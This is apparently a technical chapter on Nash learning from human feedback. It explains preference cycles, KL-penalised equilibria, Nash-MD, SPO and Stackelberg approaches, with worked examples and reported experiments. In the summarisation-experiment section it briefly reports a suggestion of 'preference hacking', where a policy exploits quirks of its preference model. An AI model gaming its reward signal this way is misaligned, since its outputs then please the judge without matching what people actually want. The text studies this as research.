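When three responses form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the equilibrium is a mixture of them. For the mixture to be unbeatable, each response must win exactly half the time against it. A response's lead over another is the amount by which its win rate exceeds one half. For A, this means that B's probability times A's lead over B must equal C's probability times C's lead over A. Applying the same condition to B and C shows that each response's probability is proportional to the lead in the contest between the other two.

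Munos and colleagues use such a cycle to argue that the equilibrium suits a divided population better than a reward model does. Each of three groups is certain about one comparison and evenly split on the other two:

| Group | Share of raters | Certain preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 − ε | y₂ over y₁ |
| 2 | 1/3 + ε/2 | y₁ over y₃ |
| 3 | 1/3 + ε/2 | y₃ over y₂ |

Overall, y₂ beats y₁ with probability 2/3 − ε/2, while y₁ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₂ with probability 2/3 + ε/4. The leads are 1/6 − ε/2, 1/6 + ε/4 and 1/6 + ε/4, which add up to 1/2. Doubling them gives the equilibrium:

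- y₁: 1/3 + ε/2
- y₂: 1/3 + ε/2
- y₃: 1/3 − ε

These probabilities change smoothly with ε, but a policy that maximises the score of a fitted reward model changes abruptly at ε = 0. Under uniform sampling, the average win rates are 1/2 + ε/4 for y₁, 1/2 − ε/4 for y₂ and 1/2 for y₃. The policy therefore always produces y₁ if ε is slightly positive and always produces y₂ if it is slightly negative, so a handful of raters can determine which response it produces.

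The contrast is weaker in practice, because that jump happens only without a KL penalty. With τ = 0.1, a uniform reference policy and ε = 0.01, RLHF produces y₁ about 37% of the time, y₂ about 30% and y₃ about 33%.

The equilibrium also doesn't represent the groups in proportion to their size. At ε = 0.1, group 1 has 23% of the raters, but the response it favours, y₂, gets a 38% share. Group 3 has 38% of the raters, but the response it favours, y₃, gets 23%. This follows from the rule above, since a response's share depends on a contest between other responses. The mixture makes the equilibrium hard to beat, and any match with group sizes is incidental.

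### The game with a KL penalty

Without a penalty, the game can have several equilibria. If raters split evenly between two responses, any mixture of them will do. Munos and colleagues charge both players for moving away from the reference policy, so the payoff becomes

p(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π, π_ref) + τ KL(π', π_ref).

They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. It satisfies a fixed-point equation, which Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, write in terms of log-probabilities. In the notation used here, it is

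π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ π*) / τ) / Z,

where p(y ≻ π*) is the win rate of y against responses from π* itself. This is IPO's solution with one change: the opponents come from the policy instead of a fixed distribution μ.

The equation also gives a short proof of uniqueness. If π₁ and π₂ both satisfy it, take logarithms, subtract one equation from the other, multiply by π₁(y) − π₂(y) and sum over y. The left side becomes KL(π₁, π₂) + KL(π₂, π₁). The right side is

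[p(π₁ ≻ π₁) − p(π₁ ≻ π₂) − p(π₂ ≻ π₁) + p(π₂ ≻ π₂)] / τ,

which is (1/2 − 1 + 1/2) / τ = 0 by antisymmetry. Both divergences must then be zero, so the policies are the same.

For the 55-55-95 example, we can find the solution by putting a policy into the right side, computing a new one and repeating. With τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the results are:

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
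| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 26% | 71% | 4% |
| 2 | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| 3 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Limit | 54% | 41% | 5% |

The first step is IPO's answer under uniform μ. Once B is the most common opponent, A's win over B counts for more and A moves ahead. But on the two-thirds cycle with τ = 0.05, this simple iteration moves away from the equilibrium and keeps going around the cycle, which is one reason Nash learning needs more careful algorithms.

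The penalty also weakens the guarantee. No other policy can do better than the equilibrium when the score includes the penalty for distance from the reference policy, but another policy can still win slightly more than half the comparisons. For example, a policy that always produces A beats the 54-41-5 mixture 52% of the time.

Even when preferences fit BTL scores perfectly, restricting the policy can make the equilibrium differ from the policy with the highest average score. In an example from Munos and colleagues, y₁, y₂ and y₃ have scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must produce y₁ exactly twice as often as y₂. The highest average score, 0.73, comes from producing y₁ two thirds of the time and y₂ one third. Always producing y₃ scores only 0.69, but it is the equilibrium because raters prefer it to that mixture 50.5% of the time. The mixture has the higher average because of y₂'s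 high score, but a comparison records only which response won. A strong KL penalty on part of the policy can restrict it in a similar way.

### Does a preference model depend on its data?

Munos and colleagues claim a further advantage for preference models. A reward model's scores depend on which responses were compared in its training data, whereas a preference model "essentially does not" depend on this sampling distribution. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the preference model's best prediction for a pair is the share of raters who prefer the first response, however often the pair occurs.

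By the paper's theorem, the claim about reward models holds only if preferences don't fit the BTL formula. The equilibrium does have an advantage in the 55-55-95 example, where changing the share of C can reverse a reward model's order of A and B but leaves the unpenalised equilibrium at A.

With finite data, the distribution matters again, as Munos and colleagues acknowledge, because estimates are less accurate for pairs that occur rarely. If 1,000 comparisons come from a μ that draws A and B 45% of the time each and C 10%, about 405 compare A with B, but only about 90 compare A with C. In a sample of 90, a true majority of 55% will look like a minority about one time in seven. If the estimate for A against C comes out at 48% and the other two are exact, the estimated preferences form a cycle. The equilibrium without a penalty then becomes 87% A, 4% B and 10% C, so a small error has brought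 back C, the response with the obvious mistake.

A neural network doesn't estimate each pair separately, so it may do better or worse than this. The ideal result also doesn't cover responses outside the data, which is one reason Munos and colleagues keep the KL penalty. They expect that developers could keep a preference model and add to it over several rounds of data collection, whereas a reward model would have to be retrained completely. That is plausible, but they don't present it as an experimental result.

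### Is an unbeaten policy a good one?

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that the goal is too pessimistic because the adversary it guards against may never appear. In the 55-55-95 example, choosing A over B lowers the average win rate by ten points if users compare the model's answers with ones drawn evenly from the three. A natural reply is that poor answers like C become rare as models improve, and A then does better on average too. I find the equilibrium easier to defend when good alternatives are common, and the average win rate easier to defend when someone can say which alternatives users will see.

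Horwitz and colleagues criticise the same goal for not being cautious enough. It judges a policy against its worst rival, but averages over raters and prompts, so a response that delights some people and repels others can score the same as one that everybody finds acceptable. A may be such a response, if 55% of raters rank it first and the rest rank it last. Horwitz and colleagues replace the average with a measure that gives bad outcomes more weight. Their main version applies this measure to the range of possible opponents, but the framework also allows for groups of raters or prompts. The new game still has a single equilibrium in which both players use the same policy. In their experiments, safety improved with no statistically significant loss in overall win rate.

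The 50% guarantee is stronger than it sounds because it holds even against the best possible opponent, where most policies win less often. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies Nash learning to image generators, says that a policy nobody can exploit represents "strategic optimality rather than mere mediocrity". But the guarantee, like a BTL score, is purely relative. If all the available answers to a medical question are wrong, the equilibrium is the most popular wrong answer, and its win rate doesn't show that it is wrong.

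In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026) raise the practical objection that randomising may be unwelcome where users need consistent answers. But language models usually sample their responses anyway, and without a penalty the equilibrium needs to mix only when every response loses to some other, so that a majority would prefer something else to any fixed answer. A developer who makes the model deterministic after training, such as by sampling at temperature zero, gives up the guarantee that the mixture provided.

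### Answering one response with another

Pásztor and colleagues propose a Stackelberg game, in which the players move in turn. A *leader* produces a response, and a *follower* sees it and tries to produce a better one. The leader's payoff is the chance that raters prefer its response to the follower's. The game has a unique solution when both players have KL penalties. Without the penalties, it still has at least one solution in which neither player randomises.

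If the three groups with rankings ABC, BCA and CAB now make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the raters, the Nash equilibrium produces A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. The Stackelberg leader always produces A, because A's worst result, 40% against C, is better than the worst result of B or C. The follower answers A with C, B with A and C with B. The leader is consistent, but it gives up the equilibrium's guarantee of at least 50%, since 60% of raters prefer C to A.

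The follower is the more useful half of the proposal. If the three groups are equal, a user who samples twice from the Nash equilibrium has a 56% chance of seeing their favourite response. Sampling from the leader and then the follower raises the chance to 67%, because the user sees two of the three responses, and a third sample always gives them the remaining one. In practice one model can serve as both leader and follower, taking the second role when instructed to improve the previous answer.

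To test this, Pásztor and colleagues trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings, and used a preference model as the judge. The leader roughly tied with a model trained by Nash learning, winning 50.3% of comparisons, and the follower beat that model 59.4% of the time. The follower's answers require an extra generation, so the second comparison isn't equal. But when the Nash-trained model revised its own answers, the judge preferred the new version only 49% of the time, which suggests that training for revision helps.

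A larger test started from an 8-billion-parameter model with a length-controlled win rate of 8.8% on AlpacaEval 2. The leader reached 35.0%, and the follower, which revises the leader's answers, reached 44.6%. But revision made the answers worse at following precise instructions. On IFEval, which measures this, the starting model scored 67.5%, the leader 71.7% and the follower 61.9%.

Koriyama and Liang drop the opponent altogether. They start with a response x from the reference policy and replace it with a new response y, drawn with probability proportional to

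π_ref(y) exp(U(x, y)),

where U(x, y) is large when raters prefer y to x. Repeating this step produces a *Markov chain*, a random sequence in which each response depends only on the one before. Its long-run distribution is unique, and the chain approaches it at a geometric rate, faster when U is close to a difference between two single-response scores. If U is exactly such a difference, the chain and the Nash equilibrium both give the ordinary RLHF policy for those scores. If it is nearly one, both depart from that policy in almost the same way.

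Otherwise, they can differ a great deal. In the 55-55-95 example, with U(x, y) = (p(y ≻ x) − 1/2) / τ, τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the chain settles at 46% A, 41% B and 13% C, compared with 5% for C at the Nash equilibrium. This is because B and C do equally well against A, so a chain that leaves A is as likely to move to the response with the mistake as to the correct one.

Koriyama and Liang also compare how many attempts it takes to offer a user in the equal three-group cycle their favourite response. Independent draws from the Nash equilibrium take three attempts on average, and a chain that always moves to the response most preferred to the current one takes two. This comparison favours the Stackelberg follower, but a simpler method does equally well. A Nash policy that never repeats a rejected response also takes two attempts on average and finds the favourite within two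 attempts 67% of the time, so the whole advantage in this example comes from avoiding repeats.

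## Nash-MD: self-play against a mixture with the starting model

The penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. To reach it, Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, an algorithm that trains the policy against a mixture of itself and the starting model. Training the policy only against itself can fail when preferences contain a cycle.

### Why plain self-play can circle

In plain self-play without a KL penalty, each step makes a response more likely if it does well against the current policy:

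π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp(η p(y ≻ π_t)) / Z.

Here t is the step number, η is the step size and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. In the two-thirds cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the policy mostly produces A, C does best against it and becomes more common. Once C is common, B becomes more common because it beats C, and once B is common, A does so again because it beats B.

The policy never gets closer to the equilibrium, which gives each response a probability of one third. The product of the three probabilities has its maximum, 1/27, at the equilibrium, and no step can increase it. The win rates of A, B and C against any policy add up to 3/2 in this cycle, so one step multiplies the product by exp(3η/2) / Z³. Z is the average of exp(η p(y ≻ π_t)) over the policy's own responses, and their average win rate is one half. Because the exponential is convex, Z is at least exp(η/2),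 so this factor is at most 1. The product falls unless all three win rates are equal, so the policy spirals outwards. With infinitely small steps, the product stays constant and the policy repeats the same loop.

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that a wide class of learning rules loops. In continuous time, if a zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every option, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes how, with discrete steps, the players drift outward and end up near the boundary, where some options have almost zero probability.

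With suitable step sizes, the average of all the policies from training approaches the equilibrium. Using that average would mean keeping every policy and picking one at random for each response. For a 10,000-step run of a model with 770 million parameters, the policies would take up about 15 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. *Fictitious play*, a classic algorithm in which each player responds to the opponent's average past behaviour, also needs the old policies during training. Language models therefore need an algorithm with *last-iterate convergence*, where the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

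### The update

Nash-MD has two parts. It first forms a *geometric mixture* of the current policy and the reference policy,

m_t(y) = π_t(y)^(1−β) π_ref(y)^β / Z, with β = ητ,

where β is the weight on the reference policy (not the penalty strength that DPO papers call β). An ordinary mixture would pick one of the two models at random and let it answer. The geometric mixture averages their log-probabilities, so a response that either model almost never produces remains rare.

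The second part improves on the mixture by competing against it:

π_{t+1}(y) = m_t(y) exp(η p(y ≻ m_t)) / Z.

This policy maximises η p(π ≻ m_t) − KL(π, m_t), which rewards wins against the mixture and penalises moving away from it. This is a step of *mirror descent* (the MD in the name), a family of gradient methods that can measure the length of a step by KL divergence instead of Euclidean distance.

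The convergence theorem below uses the step size η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), so β is 1 at first and then 2/3, 1/2 and so on. In the 55-55-95 example, with τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, this gives:

| Step | Weight β | Opponent m (A, B, C) | New policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 26%, 71%, 4% |
| 2 | 2/3 | 34%, 48%, 18% | 36%, 61%, 3% |
| 3 | 1/2 | 38%, 50%, 11% | 42%, 55%, 3% |
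| Limit | 0 | 54%, 41%, 5% | 54%, 41%, 5% |

The first opponent is the reference policy, so the first step gives the same answer as IPO. For the second step, the weight of 2/3 means taking the cube root of each probability and rescaling, which changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 26%, 71% and 4% to 34%, 48% and 18%. Against this opponent, A wins 53% of the time, B 56% and C 27%. B still does best, but its lead over A has shrunk from ten points to three. The update therefore brings A closer to B, and A moves ahead at the sixth step.

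Nash-MD is slower in this example than repeatedly applying the fixed-point equation, which put A ahead by the second step. However, repeated application can fail when preferences form a cycle.

### The convergence theorem

Let π* be the equilibrium of the penalised game. Munos and colleagues prove that after T steps

KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

The main part of the proof is a bound on a single step:

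KL(π*, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π*, π_t) + 2η².

The first term shows the pull towards the equilibrium, and the second is the error from the finite step size. The derivation also produces a term proportional to 1/2 minus the score of π* against m_t, where the score includes both players' KL penalties. The equilibrium scores at least 1/2 against every opponent, so this term is never positive and can be dropped.

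With a constant step size, the bound stops improving once the distance reaches 2η/τ. The step size therefore has to shrink, and with the schedule above, the stated result follows by induction.

For τ = 0.1 the bound is 800/(T + 1), which is very loose. The reference policy is already within 1/(2τ) = 5 of the equilibrium, because it cannot score above 1/2 against the equilibrium policy. The theorem therefore does not guarantee any improvement on the reference policy until about step 160. In the 55-55-95 example, the distance falls from 0.25 to 0.08 in two steps, but the theorem guarantees 0.08 only after about 10,000 steps.

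The theorem also assumes exact win rates against the mixture and a *tabular* policy, which stores a separate probability for every response and can change each one freely. A language model instead shares parameters across responses, and its training estimates win rates from samples. The theorem therefore shows that the algorithm has the right target, but not how long a language model would take to reach it.

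### How it differs from online mirror descent

Online mirror descent (OMD) is a standard algorithm for games of this kind. Applied to the penalised game, it chooses the policy that maximises

η p(π ≻ π_t) − KL(π, m_t).

OMD has the same KL term as Nash-MD, but its opponent is the current policy π_t instead of the mixture m_t. In the Nash-MD proof, the mixing step introduces the KL divergence of m_t from the reference policy. This term cancels because it is also the penalty on m_t as a player in the game. The two would not match if π_t were the opponent.

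The difference can determine whether training converges. Consider the two-thirds cycle with a uniform reference policy, τ = 0.05 and a constant step size of 10, which makes β one half. Near the equilibrium, each OMD step increases the policy's distance from it, measured in log-probabilities, by about 8%, while each Nash-MD step reduces that distance by about 31%. OMD would also converge with a step size below about 8.5, because the KL penalty pulls the policy towards the equilibrium and small steps don't overshoot.

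*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) proves last-iterate convergence for OMD on the same penalised game, also at a rate proportional to 1/T, so this property is not unique to Nash-MD. Munos and colleagues cite another analysis of the OMD update, by Shani and colleagues, whose rate depends on the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to any response it can produce. For a language model, this probability is tiny. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability below one in 10³⁰. The Nash-MD bound does not depend on this smallest probability, which is its clearest theoretical advantage over that analysis.

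### The version for language models

The exact update needs a sum over every possible response, so Munos and colleagues replace it with a policy-gradient algorithm, Nash-MD-PG. It samples a response y from the current policy and an opposing response y' from the mixture, and asks the preference model to compare them. It then changes the policy's parameters in the direction

∇log π(y) × [p(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − τ log(π(y) / π_ref(y))].

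If y wins by more than the penalty, the policy becomes more likely to produce it. Subtracting 1/2 makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average. A person could also judge the pair directly, which would remove the need for a preference model but require someone to be available during training.

Language models generate one token at a time, and the geometric mixture over whole responses can't be computed, so sampling y' from it is difficult. Nash-MD-PG instead mixes the two models' predictions for each token, which gives a different distribution. Suppose both models start half their responses with X and half with Y, and both continue identically after Y. After X, one model gives two possible continuations probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 10% and 90%. With β = 1/2, the true mixture starts with X only 37.5% of the time, because the models' predictions differ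 after X. The token-by-token version doesn't account for later tokens when it mixes the first, so it starts with X 50% of the time. Munos and colleagues leave the effect of this difference to future work.

The approximation also takes a lot of compute, because both networks have to process every token of y'. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) left Nash-MD out of the language-model tests in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* because they estimated that each configuration would need about 1,000 GPU-hours.

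Training also departs from the theory by keeping β fixed instead of shrinking it to zero. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that when training settles, the mixture rather than the trained policy is the equilibrium, but for a stronger penalty of τ/(1 − β).

This has little effect at β = 0.125. In the 55-55-95 example at τ = 0.1, the trained policy settles at 53% A, 42% B and 5% C, close to the equilibrium of 54% A, 41% B and 5% C. With β = 0.5 it settles at 47% A, 49% B and 4% C, so B stays ahead of A. The default in the *Nash-MD Trainer* in Hugging Face's TRL library is 0.5. The trainer also accepts an ordinary reward model in place of a pairwise judge, as in its introductory example, but this means scoring every response on a single scale again.

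Munos and colleagues also propose *Nash-EMA*, an algorithm inspired by fictitious play. Its opponent is a model whose parameters are an exponential moving average of the policy's past parameters, so recent versions count more than old ones. This needs only one extra copy of the model. But a neural network with averaged parameters does not behave like an average of the original networks, so Nash-EMA only approximates a mixture of past policies and has no convergence guarantee.

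### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested these algorithms on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and their summaries. They trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons. On test data, agreement with human choices peaked at about 78% for the preference model and 76% for the reward model. The policies were smaller and all started from the same fine-tuned model. Training lasted 10,000 steps, with τ = 0.05 for RLHF and 0.008 for the other methods.

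PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger model that was not used in the training, then compared the policies' summaries. Each figure below comes from 2,000 samples and has a margin of error of at most 2.3 points.

| Method | Wins against the starting model | Wins against RLHF | Wins against self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0% | – | 51.1% |
| Self-play (β = 0) | 98.3% | 48.9% | – |
| Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% | 59.2% |
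| Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| Best response to the starting model (β = 1) | 94.3% | 14.8% | 21.1% |
| Nash-EMA, final policy (0.999) | 97.0% | 46.8% | 44.5% |
| Nash-EMA, averaged policy (0.9995) | 98.0% | 51.0% | 48.8% |

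The policy with β = 0.125 beat every other model in the comparison. Mixing a little of the starting model into the opponent seems to help, while mixing in a lot clearly hurts. The evidence for 0.125 specifically is weaker. The win rate against RLHF drops by eight points between β = 0.125 and 0.25, then rises by four at 0.375. The theory does not explain this dip, which is too large to come from the sampling of summaries alone. The table has one model per setting, so differences between training runs could explain it. The best of several runs also tends to look better than it would if repeated.

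The poor result for the best response is more surprising, because this policy was trained only to beat the starting model, yet it did so less often than any other. Munos and colleagues suggest "preference hacking", in which the policy exploited quirks of the preference model that PaLM 2 doesn't share. But it also scored lowest against the starting model when the trained preference model was the judge and the KL penalty was included, with 93.3% compared with 98.6% for β = 0.125. It was trained to maximise this score, so its optimisation was probably incomplete. One likely cause is that comparisons with an opponent that almost always loses give little information about which of two good summaries is better.

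Munos and colleagues warn that the experiment does not show that Nash learning is better than RLHF, because the two approaches rely on different trained models whose quality affects the outcome. They also used the same settings for all the Nash algorithms and did not try to optimise them fully. They present the runs as a demonstration that the method works on a language model.

The ranking changed when Calandriello and colleagues tuned each method separately on news summaries and repeated the training with three random seeds. Nash-MD-PG won 72.9% of comparisons with a reinforcement learning baseline but only 37.9% with an online version of IPO, whose average update is the same as that of plain self-play. Adding the mixture to online IPO made no measurable difference, which casts doubt on whether the mixture caused the earlier gains.

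## SPO: one policy rewarded for beating its own samples

Nash-MD mixes the starting model into the opponent so that the final policy approaches the equilibrium. Self-play preference optimisation (SPO) trains the policy against its own samples, with no mixture and no KL penalty. Its main guarantee applies to the average of all the policies from training. Swamy and colleagues developed SPO at about the same time as Nash-MD and tested it on small choice problems and simulated robots.

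### Why one learner is enough

The usual way to solve a zero-sum game is to have two *no-regret* learning algorithms play each other for many rounds. A learner's regret after T rounds, Reg(T), is the extra payoff that the best fixed policy would have earned against the same opponents. A learner is no-regret if Reg(T)/T shrinks to zero as T grows. Training two neural networks against each other in this way is a form of adversarial training, which is often unstable and needs both models in memory.

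Swamy and colleagues show that the second learner is redundant. On their scale, the payoff of a policy π against a rival π' is

P(π, π') = 2p(π ≻ π') − 1,

so an even contest scores 0 and swapping the players flips the sign. Suppose that two copies of the same learner start from the same policy, π₁. If the first copy switched to some policy σ, it would earn P(σ, π₁). If the second copy switched to σ, it would earn −P(π₁, σ), which is the same number. Both copies therefore receive the same feedback about every policy, make the same update and arrive at the same π₂. The argument then repeats for every later round. If the learner uses random numbers, both copies can share them.

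One learner playing against itself thus makes exactly the same moves as two learners would. This requires the game to be symmetric, so it would fail for a Stackelberg game, where the leader and the follower have different tasks.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem states that the average policy after T rounds is within 2Reg(T)/T of the equilibrium. With a single learner, the proof takes a few lines. A policy always scores 0 against itself, so the learner's total payoff is 0, and its regret is simply what the best fixed rival would have earned:

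Reg(T) = max over π of Σ P(π, π_t) = T × max over π of P(π, π̄),

where π̄ is the average of π₁ to π_T. The best rival's payoff against π̄ is therefore Reg(T)/T. The theorem has a factor of 2 because it adds up what each of the two players could gain by switching. In terms of win rates, **no rival beats the average policy more than 1/2 + Reg(T)/(2T) of the time.**

SPO works with any no-regret learner, such as *Hedge*, which for a single choice is the plain self-play update without a KL penalty. For a single choice among N options, the paper's regret bound is 4√(T log N). With three options and 10,000 rounds, this means no rival can have a win rate above 52.1%. The bound is H times larger for a task with H successive decisions, so a task with 100 decisions needs 10,000 times as many rounds for the same guarantee.

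The theorem covers only the average policy, so it holds even when preferences form a cycle and this update circles without converging. Swamy and colleagues note that optimistic mirror descent, a different no-regret learner, would make the final policy converge too, but their algorithm doesn't use it.

The theorem also assumes that the learner sees the win rate of every option in each round. An extension covers the more realistic case where the learner sees only one comparison between two sampled policies. It divides the result by the probability of sampling that policy, which makes the estimate correct on average. The error still shrinks as 1/√T, apart from logarithmic factors.

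### A faster rate when one option is clearly best

Self-play might seem wasteful when there is a single best answer to find. Swamy and colleagues prove that Hedge converges faster in such cases, under two conditions. The best option must lead every other option by at least Δ on the scale from −1 to 1, and no lead among the other options may exceed Δ. The regret is then at most

1 + (2N/Δ) log T,

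so the error shrinks almost in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T. If the best of three options wins 75% of its comparisons, Δ is 0.5, and after 10,000 rounds no rival can beat the average policy more than 50.6% of the time.

Swamy (2026) restates the work in a doctoral thesis, *Efficient Interactive Learning*, and concludes that SPO "does no harm" when preferences are transitive, because it is as efficient as ordinary methods. The theorem is narrower than that. It covers raters who always prefer the response with the higher reward, since every lead is then 1, but it does not cover every set of BTL preferences. For example, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 98% of the time, B's lead over C is about twice A's lead over B, so the second condition fails.

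The 55-55-95 example fails this condition too, because A leads B and C by only 0.10 each, while B leads C by 0.90. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary. If Hedge starts from equal probabilities with a step size of 1, B gains at first, but A overtakes it on the ninth step and has 99% of the probability by the 55th. Because SPO has no KL penalty, A's share keeps rising towards 100%, whereas it stops at 54% in the penalised game.

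The bound also grows with the number of options, and a language model can produce so many responses that the fast rate gives no useful guarantee for language models.

### From theorem to training loop

Swamy and colleagues write SPO for tasks with many steps, such as controlling a robot. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt. In the theoretical version, a separate copy of Hedge chooses the action after every possible history, which is impossible for a large task. However, standard reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC) approximate the same update with a neural network, so the practical version uses one of them:

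1. Fill a queue with trajectories from the initial policy.
2. Sample a new trajectory from the current policy and compare it with every trajectory in the queue.
3. Average the results to get its reward. Seven wins and three losses against a queue of ten give (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.
4. Divide this reward equally among the steps. In an episode of 1,000 steps, each step gets 0.0004.
5. Update the policy, add the new trajectory to the queue and drop the oldest one.

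The queue usually holds 10 to 100 recent trajectories. The opponent therefore lags slightly behind the current policy, but the learner needs only one new trajectory per update.

Dividing the reward equally among a trajectory's steps leaves the total unchanged, so it doesn't change which policies are optimal. But a clumsy step in a winning trajectory earns as much as a skilful one, and the learner has to tell them apart over many trajectories. Even so, Swamy and colleagues found that dividing the reward sped up training considerably.

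The algorithm returns the single policy that did best on validation data, whereas the theorem covers the average policy. The difference hardly matters when there is a clear winner. But if preferences form a cycle, every individual policy may be easy to beat, and it isn't obvious what "best on validation data" should mean, since the ranking depends on the opponent.

A queue also works only if every attempt is at the same task, because answers to different prompts can't be compared with each other. For varying prompts, the paper's alternative is to sample several responses to the same prompt and reward each one for its results against the others. Four responses need six comparisons, and a response that beats two of the other three and loses to one gets a reward of (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. The rewards for each prompt add up to zero, because every win is another response's loss.

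Training on fresh samples has another advantage, unrelated to cycles. Suppose a model must complete "The … orbits around the …", and the only recorded comparison prefers "moon, earth" to "moon, sun". Because its training is imperfect, it occasionally starts with "earth". One version of the model then continues with "sun", and another with "earth". Both assign the same probabilities to the two recorded answers, so DPO's loss is the same for both, although the second sometimes writes that the earth orbits around the earth. A method that samples from the model will eventually produce this sentence and compare it with better ones.

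### When RLHF and DPO miss the equilibrium

Swamy and colleagues also prove that RLHF and DPO don't always find the equilibrium. In their example, y₁ beats y₂ 70% of the time, y₂ always beats y₃, and y₃ always beats y₁. The leads are 0.4, 1 and 1, so the equilibrium produces y₁ and y₂ with probability 5/12 each and y₃ with probability 1/6.

With evenly sampled pairs, the average win rates are 40% for y₁, 60% for y₂ and 50% for y₃. A BTL fit ranks the responses by these rates, so with a uniform reference policy, RLHF and DPO make y₁ the least likely response at every positive τ. At the equilibrium, however, y₁ is one of the two most likely responses.

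The paper's own argument for RLHF differs slightly in assuming that the reward model gives y₁ and y₃ the same score. The fitted scores are actually about −0.42 for y₁, 0.42 for y₂ and 0 for y₃, but the conclusion still holds. For DPO, the paper shows that the untrained reference policy has a lower loss than the equilibrium at every τ, so DPO would never choose the equilibrium. The 2024 paper calls y₂ the "Copeland winner", which normally means the option that beats the most others, but here each option beats exactly one. The thesis corrects the name to "Borda winner".

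This result applies to a reward model fitted once. SPO also gives each response a single number at every step, its payoff against the current policy, P(y, π_t). SPO can handle cycles because these numbers change as the policy changes.

A reward model refitted on fresh samples would change in much the same way, because a BTL fit ranks responses by their average win rate against the policy's current outputs. Swamy and colleagues concede that RLHF or DPO might therefore reach the equilibrium on average if developers collected new comparisons often enough.

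### Tests against an updated reward model

For this reason, the experiments compare SPO with training on a reward model that also learns from new comparisons throughout training. Both methods use the same reinforcement learning algorithm and policy network sizes, and differ only in how they assign reward to a trajectory.

| Test | Which trajectory wins | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | Preferences form a cycle | SPO's average is close to the equilibrium; the reward model's policy usually settles on one option |
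| Ant robot | The one slightly further round a circle | SPO's policy keeps circling |
| True rewards | The one with more reward | SPO learns as fast or faster |
| Flipped labels | As above, but with random errors | Similar on some tasks; SPO clearly worse on others |
| Last-quarter rule | The one with more reward, if it slows down at the end | SPO succeeds; the reward model often struggles |

Only the first two tests involve preferences that no single ranking can explain. In the three-option test, three groups of raters each care about just one of the three comparisons, and their combined preferences form a cycle. Swamy and colleagues varied the group sizes, trained for 50 million steps with a queue of 1,000, and reported the average of all the choices made during training. The theorem covers this average, but the practical algorithm returns a single policy instead.

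Frequent refitting alone was clearly not enough for the reward model here. Swamy and colleagues refitted it after every 16 policy updates. Refitting less often made the policy settle early on an arbitrary option, and refitting more often made training unstable. A better-tuned version might do better.

The Ant is a simulated four-legged robot that walks on a flat surface. The preference depends on where it stops. Seventy percent of the weight goes to direction, where a trajectory loses to any other whose stopping point is up to 45 degrees ahead of its own around the starting point. The other 30 percent goes to distance from the starting point, up to a radius of 10. Since every direction loses to another, the equilibrium spreads evenly around the circle. During training, the robot's stopping point moved in full circles at a radius of about 10.

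The circles match the equilibrium only on average. At any moment the policy favours one direction, and a rival could beat it by stopping a little further round. The preference function printed in the paper is also not antisymmetric. If two trajectories both pass the radius of 10, it gives the maximum distance score whichever one is listed first. The run illustrates self-play on a cycle well, but it only loosely tests a theorem that relies on antisymmetry.

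The true-reward test should have favoured the reward model, because a score for each step explains every preference. SPO still learned at least as quickly as the reward model approach on the standard control tasks, measured in simulator steps. On the task where a one-legged robot must stand up, the reward model never learned enough from comparisons of whole trajectories for the policy to improve much. Freezing the reward model partway through training consistently made its results worse, which supports the idea that fresh comparisons matter.

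Label noise is SPO's main weakness. If a fraction ε of the verdicts is reversed at random, every expected payoff is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. The equilibrium stays the same, but the rewards become harder to distinguish from chance. With ε = 0.3, a trajectory that truly beats 60 of the 100 in the queue has an expected reward of 0.08 instead of 0.20, and the random errors alone give that reward a standard deviation of about 0.09. SPO calculates each trajectory's reward only from that trajectory's own comparisons, whereas a reward model combines evidence from thousands of comparisons, so many of the errors cancel out.

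The published accounts of this experiment disagree. An early version of the paper reported that SPO tolerated about 10 percentage points more reversed labels than the reward model before performance dropped. Swamy reports in the thesis that SPO matched the reward model on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. The later account fits the mechanism better. Swamy also suggests that a preference model updated during training might provide the missing averaging.

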